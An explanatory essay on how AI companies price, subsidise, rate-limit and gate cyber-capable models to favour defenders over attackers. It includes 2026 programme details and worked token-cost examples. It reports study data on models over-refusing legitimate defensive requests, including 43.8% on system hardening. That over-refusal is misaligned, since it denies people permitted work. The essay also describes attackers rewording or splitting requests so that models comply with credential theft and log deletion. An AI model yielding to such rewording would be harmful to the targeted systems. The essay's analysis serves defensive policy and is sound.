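# Can prices, credits and usage limits make dual-use AI help defenders more than attackers?

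## What does it mean to price or ration a dual-use AI capability?

A dual-use AI capability is one that serves defense and attack equally well. The main example is finding flaws in software. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to models that can read a large program and report its weaknesses, and they charge by the amount used, roughly as a utility charges for electricity. They therefore decide the price, how much to give away, and how much any one customer may use in a minute or a month. Their customers include both people who repair software and people who break into it. The question is whether these decisions can help the repairers more than the intruders.

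A vulnerability is a security flaw in software, though the *vulnerability* entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, also covers weak procedures and controls. An exploit is a working way to abuse a vulnerability, usually a piece of code. A patch is a change to the software that corrects the flaw. NIST's *patch management* (2016) describes patches as usually the most effective remedy and often the only complete one. A defender is someone who uses the AI capability to find and fix weaknesses they are authorised to examine. An attacker uses it against systems or people without permission, and whether someone has permission cannot be told from the code alone.

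### Why the seller often cannot tell who is asking

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example request "find vulnerabilities in my code." This request may come from a programmer preparing a patch or from an intruder who has obtained the code and wants a way in, and either can use the same list of weak points.

A seller can learn something about a request's risk from its content. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) grades requests by how much of an attack they would complete. Scanning a private program for common security flaws contributes little, since the attacker still has to turn a flaw into an exploit. Writing the exploit as well is a meaningful contribution, and also searching the internet for targets and running the exploit against them comes close to automating the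 whole attack. But professional testers write exploits too, to show that a flaw is real, so even requests in the middle of the scale can come from either defenders or attackers. An attacker can also split a job into small requests that each look harmless.

A user's stated purpose is a poor guide to whether they are attacking or defending, because anyone who learns which wording a model accepts can use it. Linder and colleagues asked three leading models to search cloud storage for files that look like credentials, copy them, and then delete the logs. They gave each model the same instructions with two different openings, and all three refused one version and complied with the other.

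Honest users have the opposite problem, because models sometimes refuse their legitimate requests. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,390 requests from a US college competition in which students defend live computer systems against professional attackers. All the requests were legitimate, but the models refused 12.2% of them. The refusal rate was highest, at 43.8%, for requests about hardening a system (closing off ways in before anyone tries them). The models refused 21.8% of requests in which students said they were authorised, compared with 11.6% of those without such a statement. When the researchers removed the statement from the same requests, the rate fell to 13.7%. They suspect that models learn to treat these claims as a trick because attackers make them too.

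The models in that study are from 2024, so its percentages are out of date. But in August 2026 Axios reported that many defenders were still running into high refusal rates across the leading models (*OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model*, 2026).

### How the bill adds up

Sellers bill by the token, the small unit of text that a model processes. As a rule of thumb, a token is about four characters of English, or three-quarters of a word, according to OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens*. Output tokens, which the model generates, usually cost several times more than input tokens, which go into the model. Claude Fable 5.2, for instance, costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. Many models also generate reasoning that the customer never sees. OpenAI bills this reasoning as output, so even a two-line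 answer can be expensive.

Suppose a company wants a model to review its code, and the model costs $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens (invented round prices). The model reads 80 million tokens, far more than the program contains, because it rereads the same files many times. It writes 2 million tokens of reasoning, findings and suggested patches.

| Item | Tokens | Price per million | Cost |
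|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 80 million | $5 | $400 |
| Output | 2 million | $25 | $50 |
| Total | 82 million | | $450 |

Reading makes up most of the bill even though each token read costs a fifth as much as each token written.

The $450 is the cost at list price, the published price per million tokens. Many customers would pay less for this job. Sellers can store text that a model has recently read and charge a fraction of the input price when the model reads it again. At Anthropic the fraction is normally a tenth, and lower on some newer models. If 60 million of the 80 million input tokens are repeats at a tenth of the price, they cost $30 instead of $300 and the bill drops to $180, excluding a surcharge for storing the text. A half-price tier like the one OpenAI lists would bring it to $90. The effective price is what a given user actually pays per token. It can be zero for someone with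 free credits, and it can also be lower for someone with resold access, which is access to a commercial model through an unauthorised intermediary, often one using stolen or fraudulent accounts.

The company will run the review only if the findings are worth at least what it costs. If they are worth $900, the company can pay up to double the $450 cost, so its break-even price is $10 for input and $50 for output. An attacker can do the same calculation with expected loot in place of avoided losses. Neither can work out the cost from token prices alone, because two models may need very different numbers of tokens for the same task.

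### Price, subsidy and quantity

A company can influence how much people use a model through prices, credits and usage limits. It can change the price for everyone or only for particular models or customers. It can also subsidise use through credits, which are prepaid use that it gives away or sells below cost. In February 2026, for example, OpenAI committed $10 million in credits to defensive security work, enough for about 22,000 reviews at a hypothetical price of $450 each.

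The remaining option is to limit how much customers can use. A rate limit restricts requests or tokens over a short period, such as a minute, while a usage cap restricts total use or spending over a longer one, such as a month. Anthropic's *Rate limits* sets out both. The lowest standard rate limit for its Fable models is 500,000 input tokens a minute. At that rate, the example review would need 160 minutes to read its 80 million tokens, or less if many are repeats, which Anthropic does not count. The monthly cap matters more here, because customers on the lowest standard tier may spend $500 a month, enough for one $450 review, and must wait to run a second. The next tiers allow $1,000 and $200,000 a month.

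Anthropic says it limits usage both to reduce misuse and to manage its computing capacity. Limits can also depend on how much a customer spends. OpenAI automatically moves customers to higher tiers as their total purchases grow, and higher tiers generally have higher rate limits.

### Verification and filters

Prices, subsidies and usage limits change how much people use a model. Companies usually combine them with verified access and filters, which determine who may use the model and for what.

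Filters act on the request. A company can train the model to refuse and run separate software to detect suspicious activity. When that software flags something, the company may block the answer, send the request to a less capable model or escalate the case for enforcement, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025).

Verified access gives customers who prove their identity and purpose a model that refuses less. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has three tiers. An independent researcher with a government photo ID can apply for the lowest, which covers work such as malware analysis and checking whether a reported flaw is real. Only organisations can apply for the tier that allows exploit development, and they must show evidence such as testing accreditations or a redacted report from an earlier job. Anthropic prohibits some activities in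 every tier, including extortion and the mass destruction of data.

Verification can also allow some of the legitimate work that filters block. OpenAI acknowledges in *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* that its screening of security requests can block legitimate defensive work, and it removes that screening for approved users of its Daybreak programme.

OpenAI tells customers that a contract or purchase alone does not guarantee access to Daybreak. Its product listing for *Daybreak Red*, a group of security models, says customers need separate approval to use the models at all. A customer's usage tier then sets its limit, which ranges from 500 to 15,000 requests a minute.

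| Control | What the seller decides | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Price | The charge per million tokens | How much people use |
| Subsidy | Who receives credits, and how many | How much the recipients use |
| Quantity | Rate limits and usage caps | How much, and how fast, each customer can use |
| Verified access | Which identities and purposes to approve | Who may use the less restricted model |
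| Filters | Which requests to refuse or divert | What people may use the model for |

The controls matter most in combination. A price rise for everyone can favour defenders only if they and attackers respond to it differently. A discount for verified users goes mostly to defenders by design, as long as the verification works. Policy researchers use the term "differential access" for the broader strategy of shaping who can use a capability so that defenders gain more from it than attackers do.

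None of the five controls does much to limit the use of an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. The UK's AI Security Institute points out in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that a developer who releases such a model permanently loses the ability to monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model. Users can often remove its trained refusals too. They still pay for computing, but the developer no longer sets the price.

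### A test for tilting toward defenders

"Tilting toward defenders" is an easy thing for a company to promise, so it needs a definition that a measure can fail. A measure tilts toward defenders if it raises useful defensive work by more, in harm prevented, than it raises harmful work. Write ΔD for the change in the harm that defenders prevent and ΔA for the change in the harm that attackers cause. The measure passes if ΔD is greater than ΔA. Both can be negative, as they would be after a price rise that discourages everyone. Suppose the figures for one year, again invented, are these:

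- **Before the price rise:** defenders using the model prevent $100 million of harm, and attackers using it cause $40 million.
- **After the price rise:** defenders prevent $70 million, and attackers cause $20 million.

The company could truthfully announce that it had halved the damage from attacks, but it would have made the world $10 million worse off, because the damage prevented by defenders fell by $30 million and the damage from attacks by only $20 million. A giveaway that adds $5 million of attacks and $25 million of prevention would leave the world $20 million better off, although it might get a worse headline. Campbell and colleagues raise the same worry about refusals, warning that a developer that measures only how often a model helps with harmful requests may lower the apparent risk while increasing real harm.

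The unit is harm, because counting attacks or tokens can mislead badly. Linder and colleagues note that a small fraction of cyberattacks does a disproportionate share of the damage, while the benefits of defence add up across many ordinary users. A price that deters thousands of petty criminals but not a few capable groups may therefore change ΔA very little. On the defensive side, "useful" excludes reports that nobody acts on, because finding a flaw prevents no harm until somebody fixes it.

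Both changes also have to be measured against what would have happened anyway. An attacker who responds to a higher price by switching to an open-weight model of similar ability is still attacking. A security team that spends free credits on a review it would have paid for saves money, but its software is no safer than it would have been otherwise.

The test is hard to apply because nobody observes prevented harm directly. Some researchers now measure both a model's compliance with risky requests and its refusal of legitimate defensive ones, as in the benchmark *CyberDualEval* (2026). But nobody knows how to convert refusals or tokens into dollars of damage. For a real price or credit programme, ΔD and ΔA are therefore estimates based on rougher signs, such as flaws patched by defenders and intrusions by attackers.

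## Why favour defenders instead of slowing or spreading the technology for everyone?

A company with a model that finds software flaws can simply withhold it from everyone or sell it to everyone on the same terms. Attackers and defenders both lose a tool in the first case and both gain one in the second. Either way, ΔD and ΔA move in the same direction, and nobody can say in advance which will move further. Favouring defenders is an attempt to make ΔD larger than ΔA. The reasoning is more than twenty years old and began with nanotechnology and engineered germs, where the problem was easier.

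### From the order of inventions to defensive acceleration

In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that people probably cannot prevent the development of a technology with large commercial potential, but can still affect how fast different technologies arrive, and perhaps in what order. He proposed slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies, and called this policy differential technological development. In biotechnology this meant promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors while delaying biological weapons. In nanotechnology he wanted defences in place before many independent powers could build offensive devices, because a technology that many people share is extremely hard to contain.

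*Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) turned the idea into guidance for funders and regulators. It proposes delaying or halting some risk-increasing technologies and advancing risk-reducing ones, which it divides into safety, defensive and substitute technologies. Co-author Anders Sandberg gives examples in a book chapter, also titled *Differential Technology Development*. A safety technology modifies the risky technology itself, as carbon capture does with a fossil-fuel power plant. Seat belts and airbags are defensive because they reduce the harm from driving without fundamentally changing how cars work. Clean energy is a substitute for fossil fuels because it provides the same benefit with less risk.

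This can work only if people can foresee what a technology will do and change when it arrives. Sandbrink and colleagues concluded that both are "sometimes viable", and kept that wording in the peer-reviewed version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024).

The 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*, by Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, introduced "d/acc", short for defensive, decentralised or differential acceleration. Buterin (2025) explains in *d/acc* that the aim is to build technologies that shift the balance toward defence, with the political condition that they do not give central authorities more power. He distrusts any plan that relies on the right people being in charge, because central authorities are often a source of risk themselves. He wants tools that are inherently better at protecting than at destroying.

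AI companies that want to favour defenders can't easily cite Buterin for support, because deciding which customers count as defenders would make them the kind of central authority he wants to avoid.

### How well the premises hold

The case for favouring defenders depends on development being hard to stop. Sandberg reviewed a long list of attempted bans and found a mixed record, with none completely effective. US export controls on encryption failed in the 1990s, largely because code is so easy to copy and send abroad. The international ban on blinding laser weapons has mostly held, but few armies seem to want them. Controls on nuclear weapons have worked partly because a bomb requires rare materials and specialised facilities. He finds that bans can work when the infrastructure is large, expensive and visible, when few people want the technology, or when a single authority decides and enforces.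 They tend to fail under the opposite conditions.

Training a leading AI model takes a data centre that is hard to hide, which makes training easier to restrict. But demand is enormous, many companies compete, and anyone who has a finished model's files can copy them. It is therefore harder to stop an existing capability from spreading than to stop the next model from being trained.

Favouring defenders also does not rule out slowing down. Critics in AI safety told Buterin that if very powerful AI is only a few years away, speeding up the good technologies is not enough, and governments must also slow the bad ones. He took this seriously and would start with legal liability, including for the owners of equipment that an AI takes over, to give them a financial reason to secure it. If that proved too weak, he would support hardware controls that could cut the world's available computing power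 by 90–99% for a year or two. But he thinks a permanent slowdown is unstable, because whoever cheats most gets ahead.

One of Sandberg's cases relates to prices. In 2006 the United States stopped banks and card companies from processing payments to gambling sites, without outlawing online gambling itself. People could still get around the law, but it stopped a market aimed at Americans from growing. This suggests that making something harder to pay for can limit it, even when people would evade a ban.

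The argument also depends on people being able to influence the order in which technologies arrive, and solar power is good evidence that they can. Its supporters kept investing while it was too expensive to compete, and the price of a solar module has fallen by about 20% with each doubling of the total volume shipped. At that rate, ten doublings reduce the price to about 11% of the original. The Manhattan and Apollo projects also sped up technology, but Sandberg considers them bad examples because each used a noticeable share of a superpower's budget. In an example closer to cybersecurity, cryptographers have been developing encryption designed to withstand quantum computers before anyone has one that can break today's codes.

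Funding a protective technology also has the advantage that one willing funder is enough, while a ban on a dangerous technology can fail because a single developer ignores it.

The weakest premise is that people can tell defensive technologies from offensive ones. Hiram Maxim, who invented the machine gun, said it would make war impossible. In the 1960s, Soviet military censors let Pyotr Ufimtsev publish his work on surfaces that do not reflect radar because they saw no value in it, and American engineers used it for the stealth bomber. Sandberg thinks such judgements are easier when the risk comes from a technology's defining feature, such as the energy released by a nuclear weapon, and much harder for general-purpose technologies, which have unpredictable and mixed effects. A model that can read and write any kind of code is clearly one of the harder cases.

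### When one model does both jobs

A government can fund vaccines and suppress biological weapons because they are separate things. A model that finds flaws is both a defensive and an offensive tool from the day it arrives. Bostrom briefly considered developments like this and wrote that they are neutral for security if they advance offence and defence equally, unless the countries behind them are responsible.

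Spreading the technology to everyone is probably worse than neutral. *The dual-use gap*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that equal gains do not cancel out. If attackers and defenders both become several times faster, anyone who lacks the defensive tools is worse off than before.

Once a developer has built such a model, it can no longer choose the order of invention, only who gets access first and on what terms. That choice still matters because fixing a software flaw removes it for good. Mozilla used Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model, to find 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser. Schneier (2026), in *How Dangerous Is Anthropic’s Mythos AI?*, observes that Mozilla has fixed them and attackers will never be able to use them again.

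Suppose a new model can find 100 flaws in some program (an invented number). If everyone gets the model on the same day, attackers and defenders race to find all 100. If defenders get it three months early and fix 80, attackers have only 20 left to find. Giving defenders early access achieves much of what Bostrom wanted to achieve by influencing the order in which technologies are invented.

Some skills, such as writing patches and keeping an inventory of a company's devices, are also mostly useful to defenders. Buterin points to AI-assisted formal verification, in which a computer checks a mathematical proof that software behaves as intended. Bankless, a cryptocurrency news site, reports that he expects it to become one of the most important tools in cybersecurity. A developer can put extra effort into training such skills, even if it cannot remove the offensive ones.

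### Differential access

Ee and Kraprayoon (2026) write in *Beyond Glasswing* that they and their co-authors coined the name for this strategy, "differential access", in a May 2025 report. They objected that AI developers decided whom to serve by looking at harmful uses, without asking whether important defenders could safely use the capability. They proposed three approaches, which get stricter as the risk rises.

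| Approach | When it fits | Who gets access | Prices and subsidies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promote access | Low-risk capabilities, or ones that open-weight models already match | Everyone, with extra effort to reach important defenders | Discounts for all, open grants, public competitions |
| Manage access | Medium-risk and some high-risk capabilities | Verified users, in tiers | Large discounts, grants and higher limits for verified defenders and firms that serve them |
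| Deny by default | Capabilities that would give small-time hackers the power of a state, or make existing defences useless | A few vetted defenders | Case-by-case support for essential organisations |

To choose an approach, a developer first grades the model. Ee and his co-authors suggest using the UK AI Security Institute's scale, which runs from 0 (no cybersecurity skill) to 6 (the skill of a well-resourced state). A model's grade is its highest score in any area, so a model that scores 2 in one area and 5 in another gets a 5.

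The developer then grades the defenders by how safely they can use the model and how much harm would follow if someone broke into their systems. A maker of operating systems scores high on both and could get almost unrestricted access. A break-in at a water utility could do great harm, but utilities often lack the staff to use a powerful model safely. Independent researchers can be very skilled, but there are many of them and they are hard to vet. Under managed access, they would be among the first to lose access when a model's abilities rise sharply.

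Denying access by default risks what the 2025 report calls an "offensive overhang", in which most defenders are still waiting for access when a hostile state builds or steals a similar model and uses it against them. The developer can reduce this risk by running the model itself and telling software makers what it finds, or by simulating attacks on their systems. But such a service is expensive to set up, and the organisations that need it most may not be able to afford it.

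This scheme uses money mainly to get defenders to use the technology. The developer can cut prices for critical organisations that cannot afford the full price, such as utilities, and fund companies that build security products for them. It can also reserve computing capacity for chosen defenders and raise their rate limits. Ee and his co-authors consider rate limits a crude way to restrict misuse, since a low limit also makes a model less useful for legitimate work. A high price for everyone has the same drawback.

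By 2026 two companies were using versions of managed access. In April Anthropic announced that its model Mythos could find flaws and turn them into working exploits without expert guidance. It gave the model only to a limited number of companies, according to Schneier on Security's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Means for the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026). Anthropic called the programme Project Glasswing. OpenAI preferred wider distribution with graduated safeguards, and admitted vetted companies and independent professionals to its trusted access programme.

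### Does gating help those who need it least?

In Help Net Security's *Who pays when you gate cyber-capable AI models?*, Jaya Baloo, the chief operating and information security officer of the security firm Aisle, sets out the cases for and against restricting access. Her best argument for restrictions is that a capable model makes years of expertise available to many more people, beyond the states whose elite hackers do not need its help. Restrictions will not stop the most determined attackers, she says, but they can slow the spread, raise costs and give people more time to prepare, much as export controls on advanced hardware do.

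She still thinks gating hurts defenders more than attackers, because defenders need the same capability to judge how serious a flaw is and how to fix it. She adds that defenders are short of time, staff and money, whereas attackers seldom worry about budgets or procurement. If she is right about budgets, a price rise for everyone would also hurt defenders most. She compares today's restrictions to the encryption controls of the 1990s, which she thinks mainly delayed defenders.

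The burden is heaviest on small organisations. A large company that loses access to a model can put more people on the job, but a small firm or public body may have been relying on AI to do the work of people it cannot hire. Small teams also maintain much of the software everyone else depends on. The early programmes give this objection some support. Glasswing's 12 launch partners were major technology firms, including Microsoft, Google and Apple. *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, from IAPS, the think tank where Kraprayoon works, notes that federal agencies and critical infrastructure appear less involved in the company programmes.

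The usual reply is that large firms' security fixes also protect small firms. If Apple uses an AI model to fix a flaw in its phones, a corner shop owner with an iPhone gets the fix without using the model. Ee and his co-authors therefore want software suppliers and security companies that serve many customers to get priority access.

That is a good reply for flaws in shared software, but many break-ins have other causes. The attackers who shut down Colonial Pipeline, a US fuel network, in 2021 got in through a remote-access system that had no second login check, not through a major software vulnerability. The 2025 report reviews five well-known attacks on infrastructure, including this one, and finds that misconfiguration was the main problem in all five. Giving Apple or Microsoft early access to the model would not have closed those gaps. The utilities needed help, which is an argument for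 subsidising them directly or paying a security firm to do the work.

Favouring defenders also means that someone must choose them. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes AI companies as a new centre of power because they help decide which defenders get the most advanced capabilities. This is close to what Buterin feared. Ee and his co-authors suggest that an independent body could vet applicants, particularly those that compete with the developer. That would remove one conflict of interest, but the body would still have the power to decide who gets access.

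### What if attackers get the same tools anyway?

Attackers may soon have similar capabilities whatever a company does. Open-weight models trail the leading ones by some months, and states can build or steal models. Baloo advises security chiefs to assume that their adversaries already have capable models.

Ee and Kraprayoon accept that restrictions only buy time, but they think the time is valuable. They compare it to a lockdown early in a pandemic, which gives hospitals time to prepare. Restrictions also delay useful products and prevent outsiders from checking what a company says about its model.

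This objection weakens the case for restrictions much more than the case for subsidies. If attackers already have an equivalent model, denying defenders access to yours lowers ΔD and barely changes ΔA. A discount for defenders can still raise ΔD, however well equipped the attackers are.

Defenders also have to use the time that a delay gives them. China kept Covid-19 out for about two years, but its vaccines were weaker than the Western mRNA ones and too few elderly people took them. When the restrictions ended, a wave of deaths followed. Ee and Kraprayoon fear something similar in cybersecurity, because as of June 2026 AI seemed to speed up finding flaws much more than developing patches. Rushing patches is also risky, since a hasty fix can break working systems. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted airports around the world.

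They want governments to organise the work the way the US government organised Covid-19 vaccines. Officials would decide which defenders need help first, pay for tools that work inside a hospital or a water plant, and send engineers to install them. A US health research agency is already spending more than $40 million on automated patching tools for hospitals. Companies are unlikely to do all this on their own, because small and scattered customers are not very profitable. Free credits alone would not be enough, because hospitals also need someone who knows how to use them.

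### The case for broad release

The strongest alternative is to release the model widely and early. Nobody knows in advance who will build the best defences, so any list of approved defenders will leave out important contributors. Joshua Saxe, a security researcher, argues this in *Banning Mythos represents a basic misunderstanding of AI cybersecurity*. He warns that tight release rules, and even diverting security questions to weaker models, make it harder for startups, ordinary companies and independent researchers to innovate for defenders.

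There are many such people. HackerOne, a platform through which companies pay outsiders to report flaws, has more than a million registered users. Most are probably inactive or hobbyists, but the skilled community may still number in the tens of thousands, far more than a programme for a few large partners can reach. If the model were released broadly, they could all start work at once, and each fix would be permanent. Outsiders could also test whether the model is as powerful as its developer says. No company would have to decide who counts as a defender, and the attackers best able to get around a restriction would gain little they could not get elsewhere.

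I find no good answer to this argument when it is applied to a program like Firefox, whose maker can fix hundreds of flaws and send users the fixes.

 

The argument is much weaker for software that nobody updates promptly. Even when a developer works fast, a fix can take weeks or months to write and longer to reach every user. The US National Security Agency was using the EternalBlue exploit by 2012, but the flaw behind it was not fixed until 2017. Attackers can try one exploit on thousands of neglected systems, each of which defenders have to repair separately. On the day of a broad release, the owners of old hospital equipment would face more capable attackers and have no fix to install.

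Giving defenders a short head start before general sale would capture much of both benefits, if defenders use that time to fix vulnerabilities. Subsidies can work with either policy, because a discount for a hospital doesn't stop an independent researcher from buying access.

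## What have AI companies charged and given away?

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both sold less restricted security models to approved defenders, gave some of them free use, and changed their prices more than once. The table lists the main steps. Prices are per million tokens, input first and output second.

| Date in 2026 | Programme or model | Price | Who was eligible | Subsidy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
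| 5 February | OpenAI: Trusted Access for Cyber | No separate price announced | Verified users | $10 million in credits for teams with a record of fixing flaws |
| 7 April | Anthropic: Project Glasswing, with Mythos Preview | $25 / $125 after the preview period | About 50 organisations | Up to $100 million in credits and $4 million in donations |
| June | Anthropic: Mythos 5 | $10 / $50 | About 200 Glasswing organisations | – |
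| 10 August | OpenAI: Daybreak Blue, with GPT-5.6 Sol | $4 / $20 (promotional) | Approved individuals and organisations | – |
| 10 August | OpenAI: Daybreak Red, with GPT-5.6 Cyber | $12.50 / $75 | Approved defenders doing advanced testing | – |
| 21 August | Anthropic: Defender Advantage Fund | – | Organisations securing open-source software | $35 million in credits |
| 3 September | OpenAI: Daybreak for Frontline Defenders | Discount not stated | Utilities, local governments, small banks, nonprofits, open-source maintainers | $1 billion in access, training and support |
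| 10 September | OpenAI: government terms | Blue at half price, Red at the standard price | US federal, state, local and tribal governments | 50% off Blue |
| 6 October | Anthropic: three-tier Cyber Verification Program | $10 / $50 for Mythos 5.1 | Individuals (lowest tier only) and organisations | – |
| 5 November | OpenAI: GPT-6 Cyber | $20 / $100 | Selected Daybreak Red organisations | – |
| 9 November | Anthropic: Mythos 5.2 | $8 / $40 | Vetted defenders and life scientists | – |

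### OpenAI's credits and tiers

OpenAI's earlier grant programme for AI-powered security was worth $1 million and was meant to help new capabilities benefit defenders "first and most". The $10 million in credits that came with Trusted Access in February 2026 went to a similar group. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) lists Socket, Semgrep, Calif and Trail of Bits among the first recipients. All four are security specialists that already knew how to deal with a list of flaws.

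By May, OpenAI offered three levels of access. Everyone could use GPT-5.5, verified defenders got the same model with fewer blocked requests, and a small group got GPT-5.5-Cyber. *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) explains that OpenAI trained the third model mainly to be more permissive and did not intend it to be much more capable. In one example, the user asks for an exploit to be tried on a live target. GPT-5.5 with trusted access offered to check whether the user's own systems were exposed, while GPT-5.5-Cyber wrote the attack and broke into a test service.

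In August OpenAI reorganised the access levels as Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. Blue removes the separate screening from general-purpose models such as GPT-5.6 Sol. Red adds models trained for security work, starting with GPT-5.6 Cyber. OpenAI tested both models on requests for advanced attack techniques, such as chaining exploits together or getting past a login. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of these requests with the normal screening and 2.0% with Blue access, while GPT-5.6 Cyber completed 95.0%. Blue is therefore not a cheaper substitute for Red for this kind of work.

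The cheaper model can be better for more ordinary work. GPT-5.6 Sol beat GPT-5.6 Cyber on a test of finding and reporting flaws, which OpenAI attributes to Cyber sometimes writing shorter, less detailed reports. OpenAI recommends that most defenders start with Blue.

On 3 September OpenAI promised $1 billion, a hundred times the size of February's commitment, in *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026). The programme starts in the United States and gives priority to organisations with limited security resources, including water systems, electric grid operators, state and local governments, community and regional banks, nonprofits and open-source maintainers. OpenAI wants them to use the subsidised access within six months, because it expects AI-enabled attacks to become far more common in the coming months. OpenAI had already offered up to $1 million in free credits, plus technical help,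 to states and utilities affected by attacks on US water systems.

The real value of OpenAI's $1 billion is hard to judge. OpenAI says in one passage that the sum covers access, training, technical support and partnerships, and in another that it covers subsidised access alone. A banner on OpenAI's *Daybreak* page offers "$1 billion in Daybreak credits". The Next Web's *OpenAI puts $1bn behind cyber defence for water utilities and community banks* points out that none of it is cash and that OpenAI has not said how large the discount is.

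That missing figure affects both how much OpenAI gives away and how much recipients must spend. If access is free, recipients spend nothing. Suppose instead that recipients such as water utilities get usage at half price. If OpenAI counts the full list price of that usage toward the $1 billion total, it gives away $500 million. If it counts only the discount, it gives away $1 billion, but recipients would have to spend another $1 billion.

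About 2,000 approved organisations were using Daybreak when OpenAI made the announcement. An equal split would give each $500,000 to use in six months. At August's Blue prices, the earlier example review (80 million input tokens and 2 million output tokens) costs $360, so each organisation could run almost 1,400 such reviews. A rural water authority doesn't need that many. To use up the money on schedule, OpenAI will have to bring in far more organisations, each of which must apply. OpenAI's form, *Apply for Daybreak access credits*, says that expressing interest guarantees neither funding nor access to a model.

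A week later OpenAI announced terms for governments with the General Services Administration, which handles purchasing for US federal agencies. Under the terms, set out in OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026), federal agencies pay no licence fee, normally $15 per user per month, and get half off what they use until the end of 2028. State, local and tribal governments get the same offer. Every verified government body will also be approved for Daybreak Blue at half the standard commercial price. Government teams can also apply for Red, at full price.

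### How much more Red costs

In August, OpenAI charged $12.50 for input and $75 for output on GPT-5.6 Cyber, the model behind Red. It charged $4 and $20 on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind Blue. Red therefore cost 3.1 times as much for input and 3.75 times as much for output. The example review would cost $1,150 on Red and $360 on Blue. A government agency would also pay $1,150 on Red, but would pay $180 on Blue if the half-price offer applies to the promotional rate.

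The promotion makes the August gap look larger than usual. Forkast, a news site, put the premium at 2.5 times, based on a Blue output price of $30, which may be the normal rate. But list prices leave out one of Red's costs. OpenAI notes that GPT-5.6 Cyber tends to reason at greater length than GPT-5.6 Sol, and customers pay for the extra tokens.

OpenAI released a newer Cyber model on 5 November with its *GPT‑6 Cyber* announcement. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) describes it as a security-tuned version of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship at the time. It went first to selected Red customers, who need separate approval for it. On its late-November price list, OpenAI charges $20 and $100 for GPT-6 Cyber, double the price of Astra.

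| Restricted model | Compared with | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Cyber, $12.50 / $75 | GPT-5.6 Sol on promotion, $4 / $20 | 3.1 times | 3.75 times |
| GPT-6 Cyber, $20 / $100 | GPT-6 Astra, $10 / $50 | 2 times | 2 times |
| GPT-6 Cyber, $20 / $100 | GPT-6 Sol, $2 / $10 | 10 times | 10 times |
| Mythos 5.2, $8 / $40 | Fable 5.2, $8 / $40 | Same | Same |

The comparison includes GPT-6 Sol because OpenAI changed which models Blue covers. As of late November, Blue customers get fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol, the smaller GPT-6 Luna and some older models. An organisation needs Red approval to get fewer refusals on Astra or the newer GPT-6.2 models. A defender with only Blue can therefore use Sol, a weaker model, at a tenth of the price of GPT-6 Cyber. Astra costs five times as much as Sol, and GPT-6 Cyber costs twice as much as Astra.

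Red approval itself seems to be free. It lets an organisation use Astra with fewer refusals, and OpenAI lists no surcharge for this. Only the specially trained Cyber models carry a premium, and their prices of $20 and $100 are the same as any customer pays for Astra in fast mode.

OpenAI's prices for its other restricted models are also inconsistent. Its version of Astra for legal work requires approval and costs the same as Astra. GPT-6 Rosalind, its restricted biology model, also costs the same as Astra through the API. But on an October rate card for large companies, OpenAI listed a research version of Rosalind at $15 and $75, one and a half times the price of Astra.

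### Anthropic's single price

Anthropic initially set a higher price and gave more away. In *Project Glasswing* (2026), it committed up to $100 million in credits to cover substantial use of Mythos Preview during the preview period. After that, participants would pay $25 and $125 per million input and output tokens, respectively. Anthropic also gave $2.5 million to two open-source security organisations through the Linux Foundation, and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation.

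The programme started with about 50 participants. On 2 June Anthropic added 150 more, including power, water and healthcare organisations, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). Later that month it replaced Mythos Preview with Mythos 5, priced at $10 and $50, and told customers to expect the new model to be comparable or somewhat stronger. In November the price fell again, to the $8 and $40 listed in Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

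The example review would have cost $2,250 on Mythos Preview, $900 on Mythos 5 and $720 on Mythos 5.2 if each model used the same number of tokens, but token use may differ. CloudZero, a company that sells cost-tracking software, cites independent tests in which Fable 5.2 at maximum effort cost roughly twice as much per task as its predecessor, despite a 20% cut in the token price. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, so defenders who run Mythos 5.2 at maximum effort may see a similar increase in cost per task.

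A price cut also lets a fixed sum of credits buy more. $100 million would pay for about 44,000 example reviews at Mythos Preview prices and about 111,000 at Mythos 5 prices. Even without more credits from Anthropic, organisations with unspent credits in June got more than twice as much use out of them.

Anthropic separates defenders from everyone else by permission rather than price. Fable, the version anyone can buy, has cost the same as Mythos since both launched in June, and their fast modes also cost the same. As a safeguard, when Anthropic's detection software flags a cybersecurity request to Fable, a less capable model answers it. Approved Mythos users get the stronger model's answer.

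Since October the Cyber Verification Program has divided that permission into three tiers: Defense Access, Red Team Access for exploit development, and Specialized Access for testing systems such as power grids and interbank transfers. Anthropic reviews applications for Specialized Access, the top tier, together with the US government, and has moved the existing Glasswing members into it. Applicants for any tier must meet security requirements, which are stricter for higher tiers. Red Team applicants, for instance, must run background checks and use devices that their organisation controls.

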